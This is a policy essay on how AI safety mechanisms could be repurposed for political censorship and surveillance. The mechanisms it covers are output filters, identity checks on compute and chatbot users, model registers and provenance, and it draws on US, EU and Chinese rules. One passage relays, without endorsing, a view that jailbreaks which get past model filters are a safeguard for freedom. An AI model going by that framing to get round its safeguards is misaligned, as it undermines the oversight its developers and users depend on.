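# How AI safety infrastructure can become a tool of political control

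## Five safety mechanisms and four ways to turn them to political ends

A safety filter on an AI chatbot is software that checks what people ask, or what the chatbot is about to answer, and blocks anything its operator has forbidden. With a different list of forbidden content, the same software that blocks instructions for building a bomb can block questions about June 1989, when Chinese troops killed protesters around Tiananmen Square in Beijing.

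OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, has released a filter that works this way. As OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains, the model takes a written policy and a piece of text, and returns a verdict on whether the text falls under the policy. Older filters learn from thousands of examples that people have labelled safe or unsafe, so a new policy requires new examples and more training. With gpt-oss-safeguard, the operator edits the written policy instead. OpenAI's examples are mundane (a gaming forum that wants to catch talk of cheating, a review site looking for fakes), but an operator could just as easily write a policy on Tiananmen. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, cite tests in which the Chinese chatbots DeepSeek and Ernie Bot would not discuss the killings there.

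Filters are one kind of technical or legal system that governments and companies have introduced to prevent harm from AI. Each of these systems is a safety mechanism, and its operator is the company or agency that runs it and can change its settings. Five kinds matter most here: identity checks, registers, location checks on chips, output filters, and records of where media came from. Each lets its operator gather information about people and machines or decide what a model may say, and a state can use the same powers to watch or silence its critics.

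### What the five mechanisms do

A language model is a program that produces text by predicting what should come next. Developers train one by running vast amounts of text through it and adjusting its internal numbers until its predictions improve, then training it further on examples of the answers they want. They train and run models on AI chips, processors that do huge numbers of calculations at once. Compute is the processing power this takes, often measured in total arithmetic operations. The largest training runs probably passed 10²⁶ operations (a one followed by 26 zeros) in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. Most developers cannot afford data centres on that scale, so they rent chips over the internet from a cloud provider.

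Know-your-customer (KYC) rules, borrowed from banking, require a company to establish who a customer is before serving them. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes that American cloud providers verify large customers, keep records and report high-risk customers to the government, out of concern that hostile militaries could rent chips they are barred from buying. AI companies also check some ordinary users. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, users of the chatbot may have to show a government photo ID and take a live selfie, and an outside firm, Persona, holds both on Anthropic's behalf.

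A register is an official list of models, training runs or computing facilities that their owners must report. Its safety purpose is to tell the government who is building the most powerful models, so that officials can ask about dangerous abilities early. A public agency keeps the list and decides who must report.

Location verification checks whether an AI chip is in a permitted place. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips to China, but as Egan and Heim point out, nobody can recall a chip or control its use once it has left the country. A location check would give the chip's maker or an export-control agency a record of where the chip is.

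An output filter, broadly defined, is any control that stops or alters what a model says, whether developers train it into the model or add it around the finished product. The developer usually runs it. Part of the demand for filters comes from developers who cannot confidently rule out that their models would help novices make weapons. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reports that several developers released models with extra safeguards for this reason.

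Content provenance is information attached to a piece of media about who or what made it and how it has changed since. It is meant to counter deception, especially by deepfakes, which are realistic fakes of real people. The *Joint Declaration on AI, Freedom of Expression and Media Freedom*, which the free-expression monitors of the UN, OSCE, OAS and ACHPR adopted in October 2025, warns that deepfakes can drive women, including journalists and politicians, out of public life. Companies that make cameras, editing software and AI models can attach provenance information, and online platforms can read it.

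### How repurposing happens

Political control means using such a system to suppress lawful criticism, identify or punish critics, or impose an official viewpoint. Repurposing means using a safety mechanism for political control, and it happens in four ways.

1. A change of rules leaves the system as it was and alters the list or policy it enforces. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, recount a case from public health: in 2022 officials in the Chinese province of Henan reportedly turned bank depositors' covid health codes red to keep them from travelling to a protest.
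2. Reuse of records means that data collected for safety later serves another purpose. Anthropic promises to use identity data only to confirm who a user is, with an exception for valid legal process, so a court order could in principle connect an anonymous critic to a passport.
3. Pressure on the operator means that a government leans on the company that runs the mechanism. Google once censored its search results to satisfy the Chinese authorities, as Ball and Hackemann recall.
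4. Copying means that somebody elsewhere adopts a technique or a legal model for political ends. Methods for training a chatbot to decline dangerous requests can equally train it to decline criticism of a ruling party.

The Henan case did not involve an AI safety mechanism, but it shows how easily the rules of an existing system can be changed. The health code already determined who could travel, so officials with access to it and a reason to use it needed no new technology.

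The routes overlap in practice, since pressure on an operator usually works by getting it to produce a new list or a set of records. They are still worth distinguishing because a defence against one may not protect against another. A company that promptly deletes its identity records has none to hand over, but its filter is still as easy to edit. Deleting records also doesn't stop a developer in another country from copying a published method.

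### Where the line of political control runs

International human rights law is a better measure of whether criticism is "lawful" than a government's own statutes. If those statutes were the test, a state could outlaw dissent and call its censorship law enforcement. The relevant standard is, in particular, Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty that protects the right to seek, receive and impart information and ideas of all kinds. States may restrict that right only by law and only where necessary to protect the rights or reputations of others, national security, public order, or public health or morals.

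The UN Human Rights Committee, the expert body that monitors the treaty, explains these conditions in *General comment No. 34* (2011). States may apply a restriction only for the purpose for which they prescribed it, a rule that comes close to a legal ban on repurposing. The Committee also holds that punishing a journalist or publisher solely for criticising the government can never count as necessary, and that a state may not stop a website from publishing on that ground either. A government that invokes a threat must show a direct and immediate connection between the expression and the danger. It could easily do so for working bomb instructions, but it is hard to see what the connection would be for an account of what soldiers did in 1989.

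The Covenant binds only the states that have joined it. Ball and Hackemann base their own definition of misuse partly on the older Universal Declaration of Human Rights, to which virtually every state has at least formally committed.

International agreement on limiting speech does not extend to hate speech. Article 20 of the Covenant obliges states to prohibit advocacy of national, racial or religious hatred that amounts to incitement. The United States joined with a reservation, recorded in its *Reservations and Declarations*, that Article 20 does not require any American law that would restrict constitutionally protected speech. *First Principles on Human Rights*, from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, quotes the UN's admission that international law has no agreed definition of hate speech and that what counts as hateful is disputed.

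Denial of historical atrocities is similarly hard to classify. Germany and France punish Holocaust denial, while the UN Human Rights Committee says that the Covenant does not permit general bans on mistaken opinions about the past. A filter that blocks such denial may therefore be ordinary legal compliance in Germany but an overreach by the Committee's standard, unless the denial also amounts to incitement. Classifying every such filter as political control would assume what has to be shown. A refusal to discuss a massacre by the state's own troops is much easier to classify as political control.

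### Four questions for any mechanism

How exposed a mechanism is to repurposing depends on details that its name does not reveal. Four questions bring them out:

1. What does the mechanism collect or decide?
2. Who can change it?
3. How much must change before it serves political control?
4. Who would notice?

A chatbot filter that runs on gpt-oss-safeguard checks whether text breaks a policy. Whoever runs the filter writes that policy and could extend it to a political subject by adding a few sentences. Perhaps nobody outside the company would notice, since users who get a refusal don't see the policy behind it. The depositors in Henan could at least see a red code on their phones, but a reader who gets a slightly less complete answer about history has nothing to compare it with.

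### The dispute over what "AI safety" covers

The people who design these mechanisms consider them necessary because of what future models might do. Egan and Heim feared models that could let non-experts design biological weapons or run automated cyberattacks, at a time when American cloud providers had no duty to verify who was renting their chips. They also argued that monitoring large customers need not reduce customers' privacy, because providers already know how much compute each customer uses. That is true of usage figures, but a KYC scheme also adds a verified identity and a channel for reporting it to the government, which are what a political user would want. Ball and Hackemann warn that alignment research is supplying censors with tools, but they oppose stopping it because, they argue, criminals and terrorists would gain from models without safeguards.

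Civil libertarians worry more about what happens after the mechanism is in place. In their joint declaration, the four monitors accept that AI can help platforms find incitement and harassment. But they warn that automated moderation can remove too much and become censorship, and they ask for purpose limitation, the principle that data collected for one purpose should not be used for another.

In a more radical version, which Ball and Hackemann describe without adopting, adults may ask a machine for whatever they like. Nobody requires Microsoft to inspect every document that people write in Word. On this view, jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past a model's filters, are a safeguard for freedom, much as virtual private networks are for people behind a national firewall. The comparison with Word is weaker than it looks, because a capable model, unlike a word processor, supplies expertise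 that its user lacks.

Some governments count political stability as part of safety. *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), traces how Chinese policy since 2017 has required AI to be "safe, reliable and controllable" and has included the stability of the state in what must be kept safe. Registration in China works as advance approval, so a model that fails the political tests does not reach the public.

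Analysts disagree about how far the Chinese use of "safety" differs from the Western one. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies signed a pledge on AI safety, and Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, saw a surprising consensus with Western developers on catastrophic risk. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) replies that ten of the signatories had contributed to a national standard whose list of risks begins with violations of "core socialist values". Some of the risks on that list match international concerns, so Chinese and Western engineers may share a real fear of catastrophe even though "safety" covers much more in Beijing.

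The meaning of "safety" has also changed in Washington. President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers of advanced systems to report safety test results. President Trump revoked it in 2025 and called for systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas", which Ryan and colleagues read as a new definition of safety.

ASPI wants to widen the term in another direction. *'AI safety' needs to mean safety from authoritarian abuse* (2025), published on its commentary site, The Strategist, objects that technology companies use "AI safety" to mean chatbots that do not encourage crime or self-harm, and leave out protection from governments. It urges democracies to make companies disclose hidden filters, to protect the researchers who test for them, and to keep "opaque or politically filtered models" out of public procurement. The *Joint Statement on Artificial Intelligence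 and Human Rights* (2025), from the Freedom Online Coalition, a group of governments, shares the premise that AI is already used to suppress dissent.

ASPI's disclosure proposal is stronger than its procurement rule. The procurement rule is a viewpoint requirement, meaning a rule that makes a model's treatment of political or social opinions a condition of sale, use or purchase, and an official would have to decide which models count as politically filtered. Ryan and colleagues see intent as the crucial difference between China and pluralistic systems, but intent is a poor guide to whether a mechanism will be repurposed, because the mechanism can outlast the people who built it in good faith.

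Sceptics doubt that any of this matters much to a determined autocrat, who can ban a foreign model or use force. Anastasopoulos and Lian describe how Iran's government installed AI cameras to catch women without headscarves, failed to stop the defiance, and survived the January 2026 uprising through mass killing.

They also give a mathematical reason why AI is poor at finding unknown opponents. Suppose one person in 10,000 is a real threat to the regime and a system classifies 99 percent of people correctly. Among a million people, the system catches 99 of the 100 threats but also flags one percent of the other 999,900, which is about 10,000 innocent people. Better software can reduce that number, but the regime must still trade off missing real opponents against angering bystanders when it sets the threshold for flagging someone.

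The arithmetic applies to prediction across a whole population, and Anastasopoulos and Lian acknowledge that AI is better at recognising people already on file and filtering content with predictable cues. Identity checks and output filters require only these abilities. A filter also lets a government remove a model's criticism while keeping its useful answers, which a ban would block too.

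## Identity checks on people who rent computing power or use models

Cloud providers may check the identities of businesses that rent their chips, and model developers check some of the people who use their chatbots. Checks on chip rental can be limited to a few large companies, but checks on chatbot users can reach almost anyone with an internet connection. They also link a person's name to what that person typed.

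### What a compute customer would have to show

These checks are modeled on the rules for American banks, which must identify their customers, find out who really owns a company that opens an account, and report suspicious activity to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the US Treasury. Microsoft called for similar checks in AI before Egan and Heim worked out what a cloud provider would ask customers.

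A start-up that wanted enough chips to train a model on the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, would submit its company name, proof of incorporation, registered address, tax number and a list of its directors. For key staff and every beneficial owner (anyone who controls the company or owns at least a quarter of it), it would add full name and aliases, date and place of birth, nationality, home address and the number of a government ID. It would also outline how it planned to use the compute.

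The provider would compare the names and numbers with government registries at home and abroad. The customer's stated purpose is harder to verify, because some cloud services technically prevent the provider from seeing a customer's data. Egan and Heim suggest using what the provider already knows, such as how the customer wants the chips connected and how many hours the chips run.

Next the provider would look for warning signs. Egan and Heim list these but propose no numerical score. Some are matches with official lists, such as the Entity List of organisations to which the United States restricts exports. Others need judgement: a director with a post at a research institution in a "country of concern", large flows of data to or from such a country, money of unclear origin, or a request for far more compute than leading models need. The provider would report to the government any customers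 who fit a high-risk profile. It would also keep records of whom it served and whom it refused, for later investigations. Egan and Heim set no period for keeping these records.

Political misuse would most likely start with the warning signs. "Strong links to a country of concern" fits a front company for the Chinese army, but it also fits a group of Chinese exiles who keep in touch with people at home. The government writes the profile, so it could widen it without changing the rest of the system. Egan and Heim also say the check could be extended so that a provider confirms a customer follows safe development practices before providing any chips. A government could add a less benign condition in the same way. Providers can also cut off cloud access at any moment, which Egan and Heim count as an advantage over selling chips outright.

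The main protection in the proposed identity checks is the threshold, which would initially be set at the amount of compute used to train models like GPT-4, a run that cost an estimated $50 million. In 2023, that threshold would have covered a handful of models.

### The 2024 proposal for cloud providers

The US government's plan was much broader than Egan and Heim's. *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), a rule proposed by the Commerce Department's export-control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), would have made American cloud providers verify the identity of every foreign customer, however little the customer spent. The rule covered "infrastructure as a service", or rented servers on which customers run their own software and store data. The plan predates Egan and Heim's and goes back to an order that President Trump signed in January 2021,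 which targeted foreign hackers who rent American servers, attack from them and quickly move to new ones.

Providers would have collected names, addresses, payment details, email addresses, phone numbers and the IP addresses customers logged in from, and kept them for two years after an account closed or fell idle. Foreign companies that resell American cloud services would have had to run the same checks. BIS wanted law enforcement to be able to use the records, and complained that resellers who do not track identity make it harder to obtain names through legal process. The order told providers to limit third parties' access to the data, except where the law allows it.

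President Biden's 2023 order on AI added a requirement to report training runs. A provider that knew a foreign customer was training a large model that could help in cyberattacks would have had to report the run and the customer's identity to the Commerce Department.

The proposal also set out how the department would use its power to bar customers. After an investigation, it could prohibit or restrict accounts for a particular foreigner with a record of malicious use, or for people located in a country where a significant number of foreigners used American cloud services for attacks. The country-wide power is more worrying politically, because a ban on accounts from a repressive state would cut off its dissidents as well as its hackers.

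Industry groups criticized the plan as too broad and ineffective. i2Coalition (2024), which represents internet infrastructure companies, pointed out that a provider can't reliably identify its foreign customers without collecting information from all of its customers, including Americans. It also warned that the definition of a cloud service was loose enough to include blogging platforms. Others doubted that the checks would catch anyone important. ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), from a technology-policy think tank, gave the example of Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state hacking group that used valid accounts to hide in American networks for long periods. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) called the checks costly and ineffective at scale.

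These groups represent companies that would have paid for the checks, so their complaints about cost should be discounted somewhat. The argument about Americans does not depend on who makes it, because a provider has to check everyone's identity to tell foreigners from citizens.

The rule never took effect. Digital Policy Alert's *User Identification Requirement in Rule to Implement AI Executive Order*, an entry in a tracker of technology regulation, records no step after the comment period closed on April 29, 2024. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule*, an entry in AGORA's tracker, also lists it as proposed and not enacted. The training-run reports lost their legal basis when President Trump revoked Biden's AI order in 2025, but customer identification is based on the 2021 order, so a later administration could revive it more easily.

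### What the November 2026 rule requires

The United States has instead reached cloud customers through export controls, which for years did not cover cloud services. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decided in 2009 that renting out computing power was not an export, and confirmed this in 2014. A Chinese company that could not buy an advanced American chip could therefore still rent one in a third country.

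A January 2026 rule began to change this for chips sold to China. It requires the buyer to use "rigorous" KYC procedures to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely (Federal Register, 2026). According to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*, the exporter must also send the government a description of those procedures and a list of intended remote users in certain countries, including Belarus, China and Cuba.

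The broader rule took effect on November 19, 2026. BIS (2026) says it is meant to stop companies from getting round chip restrictions through data centres in third countries. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if they know that the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent company is in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. The embargo list has more than 20 countries, including China. Data centres that already served such companies have 90 days to get a licence.

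"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's 2022 H100 chip scores roughly 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. That is a lot of hardware for a newspaper or a human rights group but little for a leading AI developer. At 40 percent of their top speed, 760 H100s would need about ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations, the scale of the largest training runs in 2025.

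A provider therefore has to know where its corporate customers are headquartered and who owns or controls them. The rule, as quoted by Johnson (2026) in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, calls for "robust due diligence" on direct and indirect ownership or control. The threshold also applies to the combined compute of linked data centres, so a provider near it would have reason to check who owns its small customers as well as its large ones, if only to prove that the total stays below the threshold. Because whoever ships the chips is responsible for the licence, suppliers will want this information too.

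The rule is a fairly blunt tool against critics. It sorts companies by where they and their owners have their headquarters, so an exile newspaper based in Berlin passes. It does not require a record of what anyone says. A government could use it politically mostly through the list of countries, which Washington can change, and the ownership files that providers will now collect.

### Checks on people who use models

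Model companies hold more sensitive material because they have users' conversations. By early 2026 they asked only some users for identification. Anthropic may demand a photo ID and a live selfie. Since 2025, OpenAI has required organisations that want to use some of its advanced models through its API to have a person verify their identity with a government ID. It also estimates ChatGPT users' ages from their behaviour, and an adult misclassified as a teenager can correct the mistake with a selfie or an ID. In February 2026, OpenAI began offering fuller access to people who do cybersecurity work if they verify their identity.

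More users are monitored than are asked for identification. Software scores conversations for signs of misuse, and people review some of the conversations it flags. The company can then warn the user, close the account or, in a few cases, call the police. Anthropic's published policy has allowed it to keep flagged conversations for up to two years and the scores for up to seven.

A court can order a company to keep data it promised to delete. In May 2025 a federal court in New York, hearing the *New York Times*'s copyright suit against OpenAI, ordered the company to preserve chats it would otherwise have deleted, including ones users had deleted themselves. The order covered new chats until late September. Although the dispute was not political, OpenAI had to keep the conversations of millions of people who were not parties to it.

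In August 2025 OpenAI said that its reviewers may contact the police when they find an imminent threat of serious physical harm to other people. It said that it was not referring cases of self-harm, out of respect for privacy. In June 2025 it had banned a Canadian user over violent content but decided that the case did not meet its standard for a referral. In February 2026 the same person carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Canadian ministers demanded an explanation, and OpenAI said that it had changed its criteria and would now report such an account.

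Most people would probably want that account reported. Still, the episode shows that a government can put pressure on an operator without passing a new law. Within weeks of the government's objection, the company changed which private conversations it reports to the police. A government that counts "extremism" or "insulting the state" as a threat could ask for the same kind of change, and the company would already have the software, the reviewers and the contact at the police.

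### What happened when governments got bank checks

Banks have run checks of this kind for decades. The Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 countries established in 1989, writes the international standards against money laundering and terrorist financing, including KYC checks. It publishes lists of countries that fall short and can call on its members to scrutinize those countries' banks more closely. This gives governments a strong reason to comply, but some have also used the rules against people who are neither money launderers nor terrorists.

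In July 2020, it emerged that Serbia's anti-money-laundering agency had asked banks for the transactions of 57 organisations and individuals since the start of 2019. The list included investigative journalists and human rights groups that had criticised the government. In November, UN human rights experts said Serbia was misusing its terrorist-financing law to intimidate them. The law already required banks to keep these records, so the agency only had to request them.

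Shortly before Uganda's presidential election of January 2021, the country's Financial Intelligence Authority froze the bank accounts of civil society groups, including the Uganda National NGO Forum and the Uganda Women's Network, over alleged terrorist financing. The authority lifted the freeze after the vote. An accusation without a conviction had been enough to cut the groups off from their money during the election period.

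In February 2021 the Task Force opened a study of the unintended consequences of its standards, and it acknowledged that governments had misapplied them to non-profit organisations. In November 2023 it revised its standard on them, Recommendation 8, to require focused and proportionate measures that do not unduly disrupt legitimate charities. Charities can now cite this wording, and assessors can check whether governments follow it. But the revision came more than 20 years after the original recommendation, and the Task Force has no power to unfreeze accounts.

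A recent American proposal is milder, but it clearly shows how a change of rules can add a new question to an existing check. According to WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026), FinCEN wants to confirm that banks may ask about the immigration status and work authorisation of the owners of business customers, where other risk factors justify it. The law firm advises banks to be careful, since Congress or a future administration may ask whether they passed the answers on for immigration enforcement. The proposal falls short of political control, because immigration status is not political opinion and the rule is not yet final.

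Financial checks are sometimes cut back. In August 2026 FinCEN ended the requirement that American companies report their beneficial owners, according to Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026). Egan and Heim had cited that requirement as a recent improvement to the banking model. Law360's *FinCEN Scraps Unpopular Cross-Border Recordkeeping Plan* reports that the agency has also withdrawn a six-year-old proposal to collect identifying information on much smaller international payments. Business opposition can evidently reverse a check, at least when it applies to businesses with lobbyists.

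### Real-name registration in China

China's Cybersecurity Law, in force since 2017, requires companies to obtain a user's real identity before providing internet access, a phone number, messaging or a place to post. Users can usually still appear under a pseudonym, but the platform must know who they are, typically through a phone number tied to an identity card. Rules that took effect in January 2023 extended this requirement to services that use AI to generate or alter text, images, sound or video.

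In July 2025 China introduced a national online identity number, which people can use instead of giving their details to each platform. The government describes the scheme as voluntary and as a protection for personal data. The scheme keeps names from the platforms but not from the police ministry, which runs it and is best placed to punish critics. Hiding identity from everyone, including the government, requires a different credential design.

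The American compute rules and the Chinese system both require private companies to keep identity records that the state can use. Under the November rule, those records link a corporate owner to a quantity of chips. China's real-name registration covers individuals and links them to what they write.

### When the threshold falls

Defenders of compute checks reply that nobody spends $50 million on chips to produce political writing. They are right at Egan and Heim's threshold. The Serbian and Ugandan cases are a poor guide to checks at that level, because charities need bank accounts but not frontier training runs. But the defenders' argument depends entirely on the threshold, as the table shows.

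| Who must pass a check | Roughly how many | What kind of customer |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone training at the scale of GPT-4 (Egan and Heim) | A handful in 2023, more each year | Large AI developers, their directors and owners |
| Every foreign cloud customer (BIS, 2024 proposal) | Potentially millions, and in practice perhaps all customers | Start-ups, researchers, foreign media, people with a website |
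| Every chatbot user (real-name registration) | Hundreds of millions | The general public |

ChatGPT alone had about 800 million weekly users in October 2025, according to OpenAI. The records these checks create range from a file on company directors, in the first row of the table, to something close to a population register linked to people's private questions, in the last.

A threshold can also fall in real terms without anyone changing it. American banks have had to report cash transactions above $10,000 since the early 1970s, and that figure stayed the same for more than five decades while inflation eroded most of its value. Compute also gets cheaper. If its price halves every two and a half years, a training run that costs $50 million today will cost about $3 million in ten years. Egan and Heim want the government to review the threshold regularly. More efficient training methods might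 call for a lower one, while better regulation or a society more able to cope with AI might justify a higher one.

Evasion also extends the check to accounts below the threshold. Bank customers learned to split large sums into deposits just under $10,000, and Egan and Heim expect AI developers to split training runs in the same way. To catch them, a provider has to watch these smaller accounts and work out which ones belong together, and Egan and Heim suggest that providers share information with one another. Most of this could be done with usage figures, but linking accounts to a single customer is effectively an identity check.

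From 2007, South Korea required large websites to verify the identity of people who posted comments, to curb online abuse. The rule first applied to sites with more than 300,000 visitors a day, and in 2009 the government lowered the threshold to 100,000. In 2011 hackers stole the personal details of about 35 million users from one of the country's biggest internet companies. The Constitutional Court struck the law down the following year as a violation of free speech.

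## Registers of computing power and AI models

A register of AI models works much like a register of companies or aircraft. The law requires the owner to report certain details to an agency after a specified event, such as a training run above a certain size. The agency may keep those details to itself, share them with other departments or publish some of them. The main difference between registers is whether the owner can carry on after reporting (a notice rule) or must wait until the agency accepts the report (a permission rule). Under a permission rule, the agency could make a company wait for political reasons.

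### Training compute as the trigger

Western registers mostly use training compute as the trigger, because a developer can estimate it before the run starts. The usual estimate is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the internal numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are the words and word fragments the model reads. For each token, the chips do about two operations per parameter to make a prediction (a multiplication and an addition), and about four more to work out how the parameter should change. A model with 400 billion parameters that reads 15 trillion tokens therefore needs:

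6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations

That is roughly the scale of the largest Llama 3.1 model, which Meta released in 2024. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and so poses a systemic risk, once its training passes 10²⁵ operations. President Biden's 2023 order, since revoked, set its reporting threshold at 10²⁶. The example is well over the European threshold and about a third of the American one.

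The next table keeps the training text at 15 trillion tokens and varies the size of the model.

| Parameters | Training compute | Covered at 10²⁶? | At 10²⁵? | At 10²⁴? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 7.2 × 10²³ | No | No | No |
| 70 billion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | No | No | Yes |
| 400 billion | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | No | Yes | Yes |
| 2 trillion | 1.8 × 10²⁶ | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Lowering the threshold from 10^25 to 10^24 operations would cover the 70-billion-parameter model. If H100 chips rent for two dollars an hour and run at 40 percent of their top speed, it costs about $9 million to train, which a mid-sized company or a well-funded university consortium could afford. The European Commission could make this change without a new law, because the AI Act lets it amend the threshold unless the European Parliament or the member states object. Biden's order also told the Commerce Secretary to keep the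 American criteria up to date.

The formula covers only the pass over the training text. Developers now also train models by having them attempt many problems and reinforcing the attempts that succeed, which can add a lot of compute. A register therefore needs rules about which compute counts toward a model's total.

Biden's order covered computing facilities as well as models. Owners of clusters capable of 10²⁰ operations per second had to report each cluster's location and computing power. Reaching that speed takes about 100,000 H100s, enough to complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in a month at 40 percent of top speed.

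### Notice in Europe and New York

Under the AI Act, a developer has two weeks to notify the Commission after a model crosses the compute threshold, or after the developer learns that it will. The European Commission's *Article 52* requires the notification to include the information needed to show that the model meets the condition. The developer may argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, but the Commission may reject the argument. The Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. Besides compute, a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive, according to the European Commission. A developer that disagrees with a designation must wait six months before requesting a reassessment, and must give new reasons.

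The Commission must ensure that a list of these models is published, while protecting trade secrets. Article 52 requires developers to notify the Commission, but they don't have to wait for an answer before releasing a model. Other parts of the Act let the Commission restrict or withdraw a model later.

New York's law reads more like a permission rule. From January 1, 2027, a large developer may not "develop, deploy, or operate a frontier model" in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. Under the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), the statement must list the company's names and addresses, three contacts and its owners. A privately held company must list everyone who holds a stake of 5 percent or more, or held one in the previous five years. The developer must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the model's ownership changes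 or the information changes materially.

In practice, however, New York's section works as a notice rule, because it gives the state no ground for refusing a complete statement. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day after a hearing. California's similar law imposes its most extensive duties only on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. For a company with $500 million in revenue, a full year of New York's fines would be less than 0.1 percent of that revenue.

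The statement would be fairly easy to expand, though. It must contain "all the information required by the office". This is a new office in the state's financial regulator, and *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that it can also make rules. A future office could ask about much more than ownership without new legislation.

Both states also collect reports of serious incidents. In New York, these must give the date, a plain description and the reason the event qualifies, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*, and members of the public can file them too. California gave oversight to its Office of Emergency Services, while New York chose a financial regulator with a reputation for aggressive cybersecurity enforcement, as the law firm Jones Walker notes. The two agencies receive similar information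 but may well use it differently, since one plans for emergencies and the other enforces financial rules.

### China's filing lists

China requires companies to register algorithms and AI services that can influence the public. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*, a guide to Chinese AI law by 解, 任 and 周 (2026), explains that since March 2022 companies have had to file any recommendation algorithm with "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capability" and carry out a security assessment. In January 2023 the filing requirement began to apply to services that generate text, voices or images, and to the companies that supply their technology. Generative AI services with the same attributes now go through a separate filing. The provider of a small chatbot with a political audience has to file, while a manufacturer that uses an enormous model only in-house does not.

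The Chinese term for filing, *bei'an*, means putting something on record, and for algorithms the procedure resembles notification. A company has ten working days after launch to submit its name, the type of algorithm, the field of use and a self-assessment. Generative AI services, however, must file before they launch, and must first pass tests of their political content. The file includes a safety assessment, the user agreement, the rules for labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. An app that only calls a filed model needs only a lighter registration with the local authorities.

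By October 31, 2026, 1,245 generative AI services had completed the filing and 955 apps had registered, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's latest count, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Ten months earlier, the totals were 748 and 435, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). Filings have also accelerated, from 48 services in January and February, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026), to 133 in September and October.

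The regulator publishes the names of the services and the companies behind them. Apps must show users the name and number of the filed model they run on. The keyword lists and assessments stay private, and the regulator's count leaves out services it rejected and those whose companies gave up.

Filing takes longer than acknowledging a notice would require, which suggests that officials do more than record it. In February 2026, Beijing's authorities announced that one-on-one guidance had cut the average to two months, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026).

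Apple waited far longer for clearance in China. It launched Apple Intelligence, its set of AI features, in the United States in October 2024. *Apple Intelligence finally gets regulatory approval in China* (Tate, 2026) reported the Chinese clearance in July 2026, along with a planned partnership with the Chinese companies Baidu and Alibaba. Apple's Tim Cook also described it as "approved", according to *Apple Intelligence approved for China, Cook says in Shanghai* (China Daily, 2026). The clearance covered only iPhones. *Apple Intelligence Gains China Registration for Tablets and Laptops* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that the other devices joined the register in November. Some of the delay may have come from Apple's need for Chinese partners, so the case does not reliably show how slow the regulator is. It does show that a company with strong commercial reasons to launch still waited for the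 filing.

Unfiled services risk removal. In April 2026 the regulator began a campaign against AI products that were unfiled, had inadequate filters or did not label synthetic content. By July it had acted against more than 14,000 websites, apps and agents, according to Xinhua's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第一阶段工作* (2026). The total covers all these violations, so the number of unfiled products cannot be determined from it. Huawei added a filing check to its app store during the campaign, so an unfiled app may never reach the public even if no official notices it.

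### When checking a report becomes a search

A register relies largely on what companies report about themselves. An agency could check a reported training run by asking the cloud provider what its customer is running. In the United States, such requests raise constitutional questions, which Lu (2025) examines in *Compute Monitoring* (*Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*).

The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches by the government, but a private company can look through its customers' files without violating it unless the company is acting as the government's agent. Most American cases on this question involve images of child sexual abuse. Federal law requires online platforms to report the images they find but does not require them to search, so several appeals courts have treated the platforms' own scanning as private. Lu reasons that a duty to report only what a cloud provider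 already knows, as in the Commerce Department's 2024 proposal, would not turn the provider into an agent either. A duty to inspect workloads might make it one. The provider would have to show that it had its own business reason for looking, and there is no public sign that the big providers examine the models their customers train.

Even then, an inspection counts as a search only if the customer could reasonably expect privacy. Many customers encrypt their data and keep the keys, and some use "confidential computing", which shields data from the cloud provider while the chips are processing it. Lu likens this to locking a briefcase. The legal scholar Orin Kerr has argued that encryption creates no such expectation, because encrypting a message is like writing it in a foreign language, which the police may constitutionally translate. No court has settled the matter for data in the cloud.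 Recent cases favor Lu's view, since the Supreme Court has required warrants for searching an arrested person's phone and for the location records that phone companies keep.

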